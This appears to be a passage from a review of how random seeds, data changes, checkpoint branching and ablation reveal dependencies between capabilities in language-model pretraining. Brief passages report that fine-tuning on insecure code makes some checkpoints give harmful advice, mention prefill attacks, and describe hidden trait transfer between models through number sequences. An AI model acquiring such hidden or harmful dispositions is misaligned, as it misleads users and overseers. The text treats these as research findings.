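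The outliers are seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy fell sharply. Well before their benchmark scores dropped, both runs had entered the third state early and failed to move on to the fourth in the usual way. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* also finds that the final predictions of these two runs are unusually far from those of the other seeds. It leaves them out of its average distance between 410M runs, so that average describes only successful runs.

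Van der Wal and colleagues could predict the final accuracy of the 410M runs from how long each spent in the five states, with an *R*² of 0.99. Seed 4, the one failed run, appears to account for about four fifths of the variation, so the high *R*² mostly shows that the method can tell that run from the other nine. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much compute.

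A single failed run can make unrelated capabilities look correlated across seeds. Suppose that reading and arithmetic scores are unrelated among nine runs, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a tenth run scores 5 points below their average on both. The correlation over all ten is about 0.7. A general factor found in such data would separate the broken run from the working ones without showing how abilities are related in a normal run.

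PolyPythias also includes variants meant to isolate one source of randomness, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released "weight-seed" checkpoints vary neither the starting weights nor the data order. This may affect *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which tracks the kinds of text that contribute most at each stage of training. The pattern was broadly stable across ordinary seeds, except in 410M seed 3, and especially stable when only the starting weights were supposed to vary. If the runs meant to vary only the starting weights came from the mislabelled checkpoints, their close agreement is not evidence that starting weights matter less than data order.

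### When runs become more alike and less alike

An earlier study, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), separated variation within a run from variation between runs. Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a 124M-parameter model five times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. They tracked the surprisal (the loss on a single token, in bits) of a million tokens, each in its own context.

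They measured variation within a run as the standard deviation of a token's surprisal over the last quarter of training, and variation between runs as the average squared distance between the token's smoothed learning curves in different runs. The two measures correlated at 0.57 across tokens. Tokens whose surprisal varies more late in a run therefore tend to have learning curves that differ more between runs, but the measures share only about a third of their variance. The measures also cover different parts of training, so they don't show which kind of variation is larger.

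Many details of the curves, even sudden rises and falls, came from the recipe and recurred across runs. The time at which a model learned a token correlated at 0.84 between runs, and the token's final surprisal correlated at 0.98. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves.

Chang and colleagues infer that some learning depends on earlier learning. Each run shuffled its data differently, so a sudden change at the same point in every run can't come from the texts in one batch. Something about the model's state must have made the change possible. This is better evidence of dependence than finding that the runs learned tasks in the same order, but it doesn't show what the model has to learn first. The runs also shared a learning-rate schedule, which could have affected when the changes happened.

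Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared whole probability distributions in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025). They measured the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between five PolyPythias seeds of each size on 4,662 tokens of text. This measure detects differences that a correlation can miss. For example, if two models rank words identically but with different confidence, their surprisals may still correlate almost perfectly. The researchers found four phases.

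| Steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | nearly constant | all words about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | words according to their overall frequency |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | words increasingly according to context |
| from 2,000 | rises slowly, mainly in larger models | context used more reliably |

The loss falls throughout, so during the third phase the runs get better at predicting text even as they become less alike. They all move towards the statistics of real text, but they start to use context in different ways. In the fourth phase, runs of larger models converge faster, while runs of the smallest models finish training about as far apart as they began. The runs' predictions converge well for frequent words and function words such as "the", but for rare words they differ more at the end of training than they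 did before it.

The effect of size is probably a little stronger than it appears in these results, because the sample includes the failed seed 3, which is in four of the ten possible pairs at 410M. The cause of the turn at step 2,000 is less clear. Fehlauer and colleagues note that it coincides with the formation of induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier, and suggest that these may stabilise training. But the learning rate also stops rising at about step 1,430, and their nearest checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, are too far apart to separate the two explanations. They acknowledge that this warm-up may have affected the phases.

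Even after hundreds of billions of training tokens, a model can also keep traces of its starting weights that ordinary tests miss. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a 160M "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. When teacher and student came from the same original model, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the original models had the same starting weights but a different data order, 47% did, with a median gain of 6 points. When both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

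### How averaging can make a sudden change look gradual

Researchers often summarise repeated runs by their average curve, which psychologists know from experiments on learning can be misleading. Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, credits Murray Sidman in 1952 and William Estes in 1956 with the point that the average of a function's values is not, in general, the function's value at the average input. An average curve can therefore have a shape that no individual's curve has.

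In this invented example, four runs each go from 0% to 100% on a task within a single interval, but at different steps.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average rises in a straight line, although no run scores 25%, 50% or 75%. Four runs that each improved by 25 points per interval would have the same average. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's warning that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves.

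In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) recommend aligning individual curves at the point where each reaches a criterion, then averaging them. In the example, every run scores 0% one checkpoint before its jump and 100% at the jump, so the aligned average keeps the sudden change. As with emergence times, a lucky score can cross the criterion early. Aligning many gradually improving runs at such scores would produce a small false jump in the average.

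Averaging runs distorts a curve more when their jumps are further apart. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measured when induction heads appeared in three seeds under six training settings. The standard deviation was only about 2% to 16% of the number of updates, so an average over seeds would blur the change slightly. Averaging the 410M runs of PolyPythias around their first change of state would blur that change much more.

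The same artefact can arise within one run. Moore and Kuchibhotla note that averaging an animal's performance over a training session can hide rapid learning within it. A benchmark score averages over questions and the loss averages over tokens, so either can change smoothly while the model learns individual items abruptly. Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise. This makes sense for comparing recipes, but it would also hide a real jump.

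### Capabilities that some runs acquire and others do not

In the invented example, every run eventually succeeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks on which some runs succeed and others fail, so that final scores form two clusters. The paper is about the sudden jumps that researchers sometimes find when they compare models of increasing size. Some researchers treat these jumps as real, while others attribute many of them to scoring that counts an answer as either right or wrong.

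Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. They trained on problems up to length 35 and tested on length 40. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes. At larger ones, the runs split into a cluster that mostly failed and a cluster that mostly succeeded. As size increased further, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of successful runs rose gradually.

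A study with one run per size could be misleading because it can show a sudden jump even when the average score rises evenly. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four increasing sizes. The average score rises evenly from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%, while the median jumps from 0% to 90% between the second and third sizes. Someone who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of finding a single clean jump from 0% to 90%, which may fall between any two neighbouring sizes.

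As a shortcut for studying a larger model, Zhao and colleagues took the finished Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training it on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most models scored near 0% because they didn't produce a valid answer. With 10%, one cluster of models stayed near 0% and another reached at least the guessing level of 25%. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. The 1.5B version already did so with 10%.

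In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. With three layers, scores centred on about 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but not all had learned the same rule.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy, so right-or-wrong scoring can't fully explain them. But loss on the general training text formed one smooth cluster. Runs with similar overall loss can therefore differ greatly in one capability.

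Because these experiments vary model size or data, they don't show whether a capability appears suddenly during training. A failed run might have succeeded with more steps, though this is less likely for the addition models, which had finished learning their training problems. The MMLU result is narrower, because its two clusters differ mainly in whether the model had learned the answer format, and all 80 models got most of their weights from the same run.

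The work still matters for claims about suddenness, because a capability may appear suddenly in each run while its average over runs and the probability that a run acquires it change gradually. Such claims need to specify which of these they concern. To test such a claim about training time, researchers would need to follow many seeds through closely spaced checkpoints, which PolyPythias already allows on a modest scale for small models.

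### How many runs a claim needs

A single run can prove that an outcome is possible, but it is very weak evidence that the outcome is usual. If the only run shows a certain learning order, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs with that order starts at 2.5%. If three out of three runs show it, the interval starts at 29%, and if ten out of ten do, it starts at 69%. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. If one run in five fails to acquire a capability, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all acquire it, and an 11% chance that ten will.

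Comparisons between recipes need fewer runs when the effect is large. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short first phase of training on artificial data, mostly with one run per setting. It repeated an important 3B comparison with three seeds, and the large gains on HellaSwag and on predicting a passage's last word appeared every time. The effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

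Estimating correlations between capabilities takes the most runs. A correlation of 0.5 over ten seeds has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86, and with 80 seeds the interval is still 0.31 to 0.65. The ten seeds per size in PolyPythias are therefore enough to test whether a learning phase recurs, but too few to determine which capabilities vary together when the recipe is fixed.

Repeated training runs are already rare for models well below the size of the leading ones. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) mentions two recent comparisons at 1B to 8B parameters that used one run per method. Heineman and colleagues consider training several large models too expensive for most development work. A second run with a new seed costs as much as the first, and a developer with that money will usually get a better product by spending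 it on a larger model or longer training.

Developers may have more reason to repeat training runs if they run out of text before compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* studies ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models, and finds that varying either the starting weights or the data order gives most of the benefit. For now, the substitute that takes less compute is to start several continuations from one trained model, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen. These continuations can show how much the outcome depends on chance after that point, but not how differently the earlier training might have gone.

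## What changing the training from a checkpoint shows

Suppose that in every training run, the model learns to add before it learns to multiply, and when it learns one late, it also learns the other late. This could be because multiplication depends on addition, or because both depend on handling digits and addition takes less practice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change how a model learns one skill and see what happens to the other.

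Researchers branch a training run by copying a checkpoint together with its optimiser state and continuing to train both copies. One copy gets the original data, and the other gets the same data in the same order with a single change, such as the removal of texts that contain sums. The difference between their final scores is the effect of the change. If the branch without sums learns multiplication later than the other branch but learns translation at the same time, multiplication probably depends on something the model learns from those texts.

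Researchers can resume training from the same checkpoint with and without a change, which lets them nearly observe what would have happened without it. A teacher who gives a pupil extra lessons can't make this comparison for that pupil. The comparison is inexact because processors working in parallel add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow during training. *The FID Lottery*, a 2026 study of image generators, measured this effect by retraining a model 24 times with every random choice fixed. It is therefore worth repeating the run without the change.

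### The effect on one run and the average over reruns

Let *Y*ᵣ(0) be the final score of run *r* without the change and *Y*ᵣ(1) its score with the change. The effect on this run is

effect on run *r* = *Y*ᵣ(1) − *Y*ᵣ(0)

The average effect is the mean of these differences over all the runs the same recipe could produce with different seeds. The two can differ a lot, as in this invented example.

| | Without the change | With the change | Effect |
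|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Run 2 | 64 | 63 | −1 |
| Run 3 | 56 | 64 | +8 |
| Run 4 | 62 | 59 | −3 |
| Average | 60.5 | 63.5 | +3 |

Researchers would find a large benefit if they branched only run 1 but harm if they branched only run 4. Either result would be correct for that run but would not measure the average effect across runs.

Biderman and colleagues draw this distinction for data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training texts, and complain that researchers often confuse the two effects. Suppose that a text adds 4 units to some behaviour if it comes in the last tenth of training and 0.5 units if it comes earlier. Its average effect over random orders is 0.85, which is wrong for any actual model because the effect in a single run is either 4 or 0.5.

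Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show what this means for prediction. If *f* is the outcome of a random rerun and *p* is a fixed prediction of it, then

average of (*p* − *f*)² = (*p* − average of *f*)² + variance of *f*

A better method can shrink the first term on the right but not the second, which comes from the seed. If final losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, a perfect prediction of the average will typically miss an individual run by about 0.03. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the starting weights and the data order, so that the outcome depends only on which examples they include in training.

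Their method gives every training example a weight, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it is left out. It then calculates how quickly the outcome changes as each weight changes, following the effect through every step of training. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their rates. To check the predictions, they removed random 1% subsets of the examples and retrained. For a 2B language model trained on instructions, the predicted and actual losses correlated at 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods.

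The calculation assumes that effects are roughly proportional to the size of the change, and many standard training procedures need adjusting before this holds. Removing a random 1% of the training data is also a mild change. Removing every text that contains arithmetic would test the approximation much more harshly, and is closer to what is needed to study how skills depend on each other. The advantage of the method is that one calculation can predict how removing any subset of the data would affect a given outcome, using about as much compute as a training run, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026).

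Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging single-run predictions over many seeds gives the average effect. The single-run effects can't be recovered from that average. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that an example's true effect varies between runs, particularly with the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, add that some examples greatly change the distribution of outcomes without necessarily changing its mean. For example, a text that raised a score by 10 points in half of all runs and lowered it by 10 in the rest would have an average effect of zero.

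### Experiments inside a single run

Sometimes the original run already contains a usable comparison. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how much a model memorises from a batch of text without any retraining. It uses difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. For texts that the model trains on at step *g*, the estimated memorisation at a later checkpoint *c* is

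(change in score from just before *g* to *c* on those texts) − (change over the same period on texts that the model never trains on)

Suppose the average log-probability of the trained texts rises from −3.00 to −2.70, and that of the held-out texts rises from −3.10 to −2.95. The gains are 0.30 and 0.15, so the estimated memorisation is the difference between them, 0.15.

This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have improved equally without training on the batch. Random shuffling makes this plausible. The estimate also assumes that a text has no effect before the model trains on it. The method works with a single run because the run contains a great many texts. It is less suited to measuring general skills. If a batch teaches the model something about grammar, the model also improves on the held-out texts, and the subtraction removes this shared improvement.

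In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens, modifying 1.8% of them for the experiments, and used the original model as the control. The two models scored 55.15% and 55.51% on 10,000 benchmark questions, so the experiments did little harm to general performance.

One experiment replaced 0.09% of the training data with artificial mathematics problems. The model got much better at such problems and could solve some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Another experiment adjusted how often invented facts appeared in the data every 1,000 training steps, to keep the model's knowledge of them close to a target. At the end, the model answered 25% of questions about these facts correctly. Five further experiments replicated earlier studies, each of which had needed its own training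 run.

Running experiments together is valid only if they don't interfere with each other. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 full training runs, so Bordt and Pawelczyk instead trained short branches from the original model's checkpoint at step 100,000. They trained each branch for 100 steps with the saved optimiser state, replacing about 1% of the tokens with data from one experiment. Then they measured the outcomes of all the experiments in every branch.

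To see how much the outcomes vary on their own, they also trained for 2,000 steps without changing anything and measured the outcomes throughout. They counted an effect as real only if it was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of these measurements. By this standard, no experiment affected another's outcome.

This checks only whether experiment B alone changes the outcome of experiment A, but B might do nothing on its own and still weaken A's effect when the two are combined. Bordt and Pawelczyk partly address this with a branch that contains all the experiments, where each outcome was close to its value in the branch with only that experiment. They could not test their verbatim memorisation experiment, because it requires certain texts to be absent throughout training. By step 100,000 the model had already trained on those texts many times, and leaving them out for the next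 100 steps made no difference.

### Which skills move when a model practises one

The same branching method can show whether two capabilities are connected. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the procedure with ten standard benchmarks, adding four copies of one benchmark's questions and correct answers to each branch's training data. Training on ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, although the added text made up only about 0.15% of that branch's training data. These two sets of science questions had an almost perfect correlation across the pooled checkpoints of DataDecide, but growth in compute could have produced that correlation. Compute can't explain the 6.2-point gain, since the branches trained for equally long. Several other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other.

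The result still doesn't show that a model needs ARC-Easy skills before it can answer ARC-Challenge questions. The added text might have taught the model the question format, or facts that both benchmarks use. The main weakness of branches as tests of dependence is that a change in the data rarely alters only one capability.

One remedy is to improve the same skill in several ways. Suppose two sets of texts both raise single-step arithmetic by 10 points, but the first also raises multi-step arithmetic by 6 points and the second raises it by only 1. If the texts affected multi-step arithmetic only by improving single-step arithmetic, both sets should have raised it equally. The model must therefore have learned something else from the first set that multi-step problems need. Similar gains in multi-step arithmetic from many different sets of texts would be much better evidence that single-step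 arithmetic supports it.

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of experiment to define dependence between skills. Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if training on an equal mixture of A and B takes no more data to reach a target loss on B than training on B alone. The test is demanding because only half of the mixture is about B.

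The researchers first tested the idea on artificial logic puzzles in which each variable's value depends on the one before it. Starting from a small pretrained model, they trained one copy only on questions about the third variable and another on an equal mixture of questions about the first three. The second copy reached the same loss in 35.9% fewer steps. Since only a third of its data was about the third variable, it needed about 21% as many of those questions as the first copy.

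The gains were smaller on real tasks. One model was trained only to generate Spanish questions. Another had the same amount of training, but used a quarter of its data for that task and the rest for generating English questions and answering questions in both languages. Its loss on generating Spanish questions was 4.1% lower than the first model's. Adding a text-matching task lowered the loss by 11% on stance detection, which means judging whether a text is for or against something.

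A prerequisite in this sense is any skill that helps a model learn another skill, whether or not the other skill requires it. In three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, although the ones digit can be calculated without the tens.

The pattern of dependence also changes with how researchers divide the data into skills. Mayee Chen and colleagues graphed which skills help which others in three collections of text. They found 97.4% of the possible links when the skills were types of instruction, 42.7% when they were categories of task, and 3.9% when they were sources of legal text. The instruction graph looks like one general ability and the legal graph like many separate ones, so a claim about how far capabilities depend on each other means little unless we know how they are divided. The sparse legal graph also suggests that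 mixing in other text doesn't automatically help.

Training on one skill can also make a model worse at another. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 models with 1B and 4B parameters and identified forgetting as a problem when models continue training on text from a narrow domain. In a run with a fixed number of tokens, a branch with more mathematics also has less of other material. If translation gets worse in that branch, the two skills may compete for the model's capacity, or the branch may contain too little translation. A third branch that replaces the same translated texts with neutral material instead of mathematics would help distinguish these explanations.

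### Blocking a structure while it forms

Researchers can also change what happens inside the model during training without changing the data. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this with BERT, an older language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. BERT's attention heads determine which other words it draws on when it processes a given word. Between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, some heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's scores rose on BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

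This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern. But across 25 finished models trained with different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate significantly with BLiMP scores. Someone with only this result would probably have concluded that the pattern was a side effect.

To test this, Angelica Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (attention between grammatically related words)

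A positive *λ* penalises the attention pattern and a negative one rewards it. They trained three models for each setting, each with a different random seed, and compared them after 100,000 steps. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Attention pattern | Ordinary loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
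| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the pattern lowered the BLiMP score from 0.74 to 0.67. It also raised the ordinary loss and lowered the GLUE score, so the BLiMP drop could be part of a general decline. But rewarding the pattern (second row) harmed loss and GLUE much more and left BLiMP unchanged, which suggests that general damage does not automatically reduce grammatical ability. The stronger pattern in those models may, however, have made up for the harm.

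Angelica Chen's team calls the pattern necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong. With the pattern suppressed, the model still scored 0.67, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the team acknowledges that the model finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The drop in score is also only about twice its standard error. Grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty may have weakened attention to nearby words in general. The team accepts that suppression could have affected some closely related structure instead.

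The experiment still shows why a zero correlation between two capabilities across seeds is weak evidence that they are independent. If grammatical ability requires the attention pattern to reach a certain strength, and every ordinary run reaches it, small differences in strength between runs won't affect grammar. Only an intervention that pushes the pattern below that level would reveal the dependence.

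In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened more precisely. They trained a two-layer transformer on a simple matching task. Each example showed two pictures of written characters with random labels, followed by a third picture, and the model had to give the label of the matching character. For a long time, the model guessed between the two labels and was right half the time, but then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

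The method, called clamping, fixes the output of one part of the model at the correct value from the start of training, while the other parts learn as usual. It showed that the solution has three parts. One passes information about each item to the next position, another finds the matching picture, and the last copies its label to the output. When all three had to develop together, the change took about 200,000 steps. With the first part supplied, it took about 75,000. When only the copying was left to learn, the model improved gradually, without a jump.

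Simple algebra shows how three gradual processes can produce a sudden change. Suppose the three parts have strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and the model succeeds to the extent that their product is close to 1. With a loss of ½(1 − *abc*)², training changes *a* at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*)

If all three strengths are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are clamped at 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. Each part improves very slowly while the others are weak, so all three stay weak for a long time and then rise together. This resembles the mutualism model of intelligence, in which each process helps the others to grow. Here, researchers confirmed that the parts help each other by supplying each one directly.

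Singh and colleagues could also explain delays in learning. Adding more kinds of character delayed only the learning of matching, while adding more labels delayed only the learning of copying. Both changes delay the jump in accuracy, so the researchers could not have identified which part was responsible from accuracy alone.

Clamping also showed that a component can matter for learning without being needed afterwards. Most of the eight heads in the second layer were redundant in the finished model, and any one of them could eventually learn the task by itself, but models with a single active head took longer to learn it. However, clamping requires researchers to know the correct output of each part, which they do for a tiny model with an artificial task but hardly ever for translation or arithmetic in a large one.

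### Training on logic before language

The earliest point to branch a run is before its first text. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a 254M-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, where it had to produce the next step of a derivation. They then discarded the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Other models began with formal bracket languages or simple algorithms such as sorting, or started directly on web text. The last column of the table below gives the average accuracy on 17 of the simple tasks that Emmy Liu and co-workers used to study learning order.

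| First phase | Final perplexity | Accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| algorithms | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| bracket languages | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| logic | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The model that began with logic reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a first phase. Extra training can't explain this, since an equally long first phase on algorithms gave no benefit on these tasks. Here too, models with equal loss differ in skill. The models that began with brackets and with logic have the same perplexity, but their scores on the tasks differ by 7.1 points.

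The gain was clearest in word forms, reading comprehension and tasks that combine several operations, while all four models scored around 80% on BLiMP. In an earlier experiment with 3B models, a first phase of training on artificial data also hardly changed scores on a grammar benchmark. If one general ability determined all these scores, a change that raised some of them by several points should also have raised the others. But BLiMP scores level off early, so they may have had little room to rise.

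The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the advantage a little, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first phase reached 80%. This would have excluded any task that only the ordinary model learned. This selection can't explain the difference between logic and the other first phases, because every first phase had the same chance of getting a task included.

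### How much depends on the starting checkpoint

The effect of a change can depend on its timing. In Angelica Chen's experiments, models recovered fully if the suppression ended at step 3,000. Ending it much later prevented the attention pattern from ever forming properly, but did only limited damage to the scores. The results were worst on every measure when the suppression ended in between, at around step 6,000, as the suppressed models were switching to another strategy.

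The harm at step 6,000 may have come from the abruptness of the switch and had little to do with grammar. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that sudden shifts in the data disrupt pretraining, and their validation loss rose slightly when they replaced 5% of the tokens. A good branching experiment therefore needs a control, such as a branch that swaps in an equal amount of unrelated text.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why timing matters, in which the influence of one training example on another can peak sharply, or change from helpful to harmful, when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. For example, a text about sparrows might at first help a model predict texts about eagles, because both describe features that birds share, but might hurt once the model is learning what distinguishes the two. They found such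 changes in a small model learning a hierarchy of categories. In language models, they found that the influence between tokens changed in line with known stages of development.

Wen and colleagues used branches to study the sudden swings between shallow and general answers that they had found in Olmo 3 32B. They continued training one checkpoint on three selections of pretraining data. One selection was random, and the other two were data that had strengthened either pattern-matching or real problem-solving in the original run, as measured by the arithmetic test with answers of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The branch with random data kept swinging, while the other two became stable, one in pattern-matching and the other in problem-solving.

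Because all three branches started from identical weights, this is much better evidence that the data causes the swings than any correlation from the original run. Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as small and preliminary, and it targeted only one test. Even datasets within the same test mostly correlated weakly in the original run, so data that steadies this test might not steady the others and might even make them worse.

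They also gave the same further training to two checkpoints of the 32B model, taken after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. The earlier one had done better on their tests of generalisation. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it scored 36.3% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, against 29.8% for the later one. After general fine-tuning, it was also more robust to attacks that begin the model's answer with harmful words (53% against 21%). It generalised better than the final pretraining checkpoint, and checkpoints sampled from around the two did not beat it.

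This experiment applies the same fine-tuning to two different checkpoints. The 6.5-point difference on GPQA is therefore a difference in final scores. Comparing the effects of fine-tuning would require subtracting each checkpoint's score before it. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so chance could also account for a few of the points. The choice of checkpoints is less of a worry, because Wen and colleagues based it on other tests. Repeating the fine-tuning on several high-scoring and several low-scoring checkpoints would show whether those tests predict the outcome.

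In a related experiment, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints on computer code with security flaws, which is known to make some models give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over pretraining. Testing only one checkpoint could therefore have suggested either effect. Some of these reversals may be noise, since measurement error often changes the apparent sign of a small effect.

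### Short branches and lasting effects

A branch of 100 steps measures a change's effect within those steps, which may be very different from the effect that remains at the end of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk followed single batches of text and found that the model's loss on a batch kept falling for about 25 steps after the model trained on it, then slowly rose as the model forgot the batch. A branch that stops near the low point will exaggerate the lasting effect.

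Bordt and Pawelczyk's contamination experiments give a rough idea of the difference between a short branch and a full run. In a 100-step branch, repeating the ARC-Easy questions four times raised the score on another benchmark by 6.2 points. In the full run, four repetitions of benchmark questions spread over 100,000 steps raised the score on the questions themselves by only about one point. The effect also shrank when they spread the same number of questions over 500 steps instead of 50.

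Models can also catch up after a bad start or lose an early lead. BERT models with the attention pattern suppressed until step 3,000 were ahead at step 100,000, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The advantage from logic training, however, was still large after 100 billion tokens. There seems to be no general rule for telling from a short branch which effects will last, so a claim about dependence should include the length of the branch. If a model in a branch without sums learns multiplication late but eventually reaches the usual level, addition speeds up the learning of multiplication but isn't essential to it.

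Short branches are better at showing which outcomes respond to a change than how large the final response will be. Bordt and Pawelczyk found much the same pattern of connections between benchmarks whether they trained for 50, 100 or 500 steps. The pattern was also similar when they started from the checkpoint at step 1,000,000 instead of 100,000, though the connections were slightly stronger at the later checkpoint.

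### Whether another run would respond in the same way

The size of an effect can change greatly between models even when its direction does not. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their 100-step branches with larger versions of OLMo 2. Training on the artificial mathematics problems raised accuracy on easy problems by 45.4 points in the 1B model, 18.2 in the 7B model and 7.6 in the 13B model. The 7B model could already solve about 80% of the problems, which left it little room to improve, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that the larger models learned less.

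A given kind of text may also be most useful at different stages of training in different models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* tracks which texts contribute least to learning at each stage. In Pythia's 160M runs, scientific and technical texts tended to make up a growing share of this group as training went on. In the 410M runs, they were prominent in the group early and became less so. Continuing training from a halfway checkpoint without such texts might therefore affect the two sizes differently.

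Runs of the same size and recipe can also differ in ways that ordinary tests may not reveal. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models with five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Both choices affected accuracy on new kinds of questions about equally, but neither affected accuracy on questions like those in training. A change in training could therefore affect two runs identically on a standard benchmark but differently on unfamiliar problems.

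To solve this, researchers need to branch several separate training runs at the same step, because branches from a single checkpoint all share the same earlier history. PolyPythias makes this possible for small models by providing public checkpoints for ten seeds per size. A 100-step branch takes less than a thousandth of the compute of a full 143,000-step run.

Ten runs may still be too few if they respond very differently to the change. In the invented example at the start of this section, the four effects have a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 5.8. If ten runs gave the same mean and spread, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect would be about −1 to 7, so the change could help or harm on average. The interval would exclude zero only with about 20 runs.

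## What disabling internal parts at successive checkpoints shows

Researchers can also look for shared mechanisms without further training. They load a checkpoint, switch off one internal part, and give it the same questions as the intact checkpoint. Both copies have had the same training, so differences in compute or data can't explain a change in score. If reading and arithmetic both get worse, the model was relying on that part for both at that point in training.

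### How researchers disable or steer part of a model

A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates weights for that token and the earlier ones, then passes on a weighted mix of their information. The MLP block processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running internal state, which later layers take as input. Head (3,2) means head 2 in layer 3.

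Ablation means disabling a part. In zero ablation, researchers replace its output with zeros. In mean ablation, they replace it with the part's average output over many texts, which removes the information about the current text but keeps later layers closer to the inputs they normally get. The effect of disabling part *c* on task *j* at checkpoint *t* is

effect(*c*, *j*, *t*) = intact score − score without *c*

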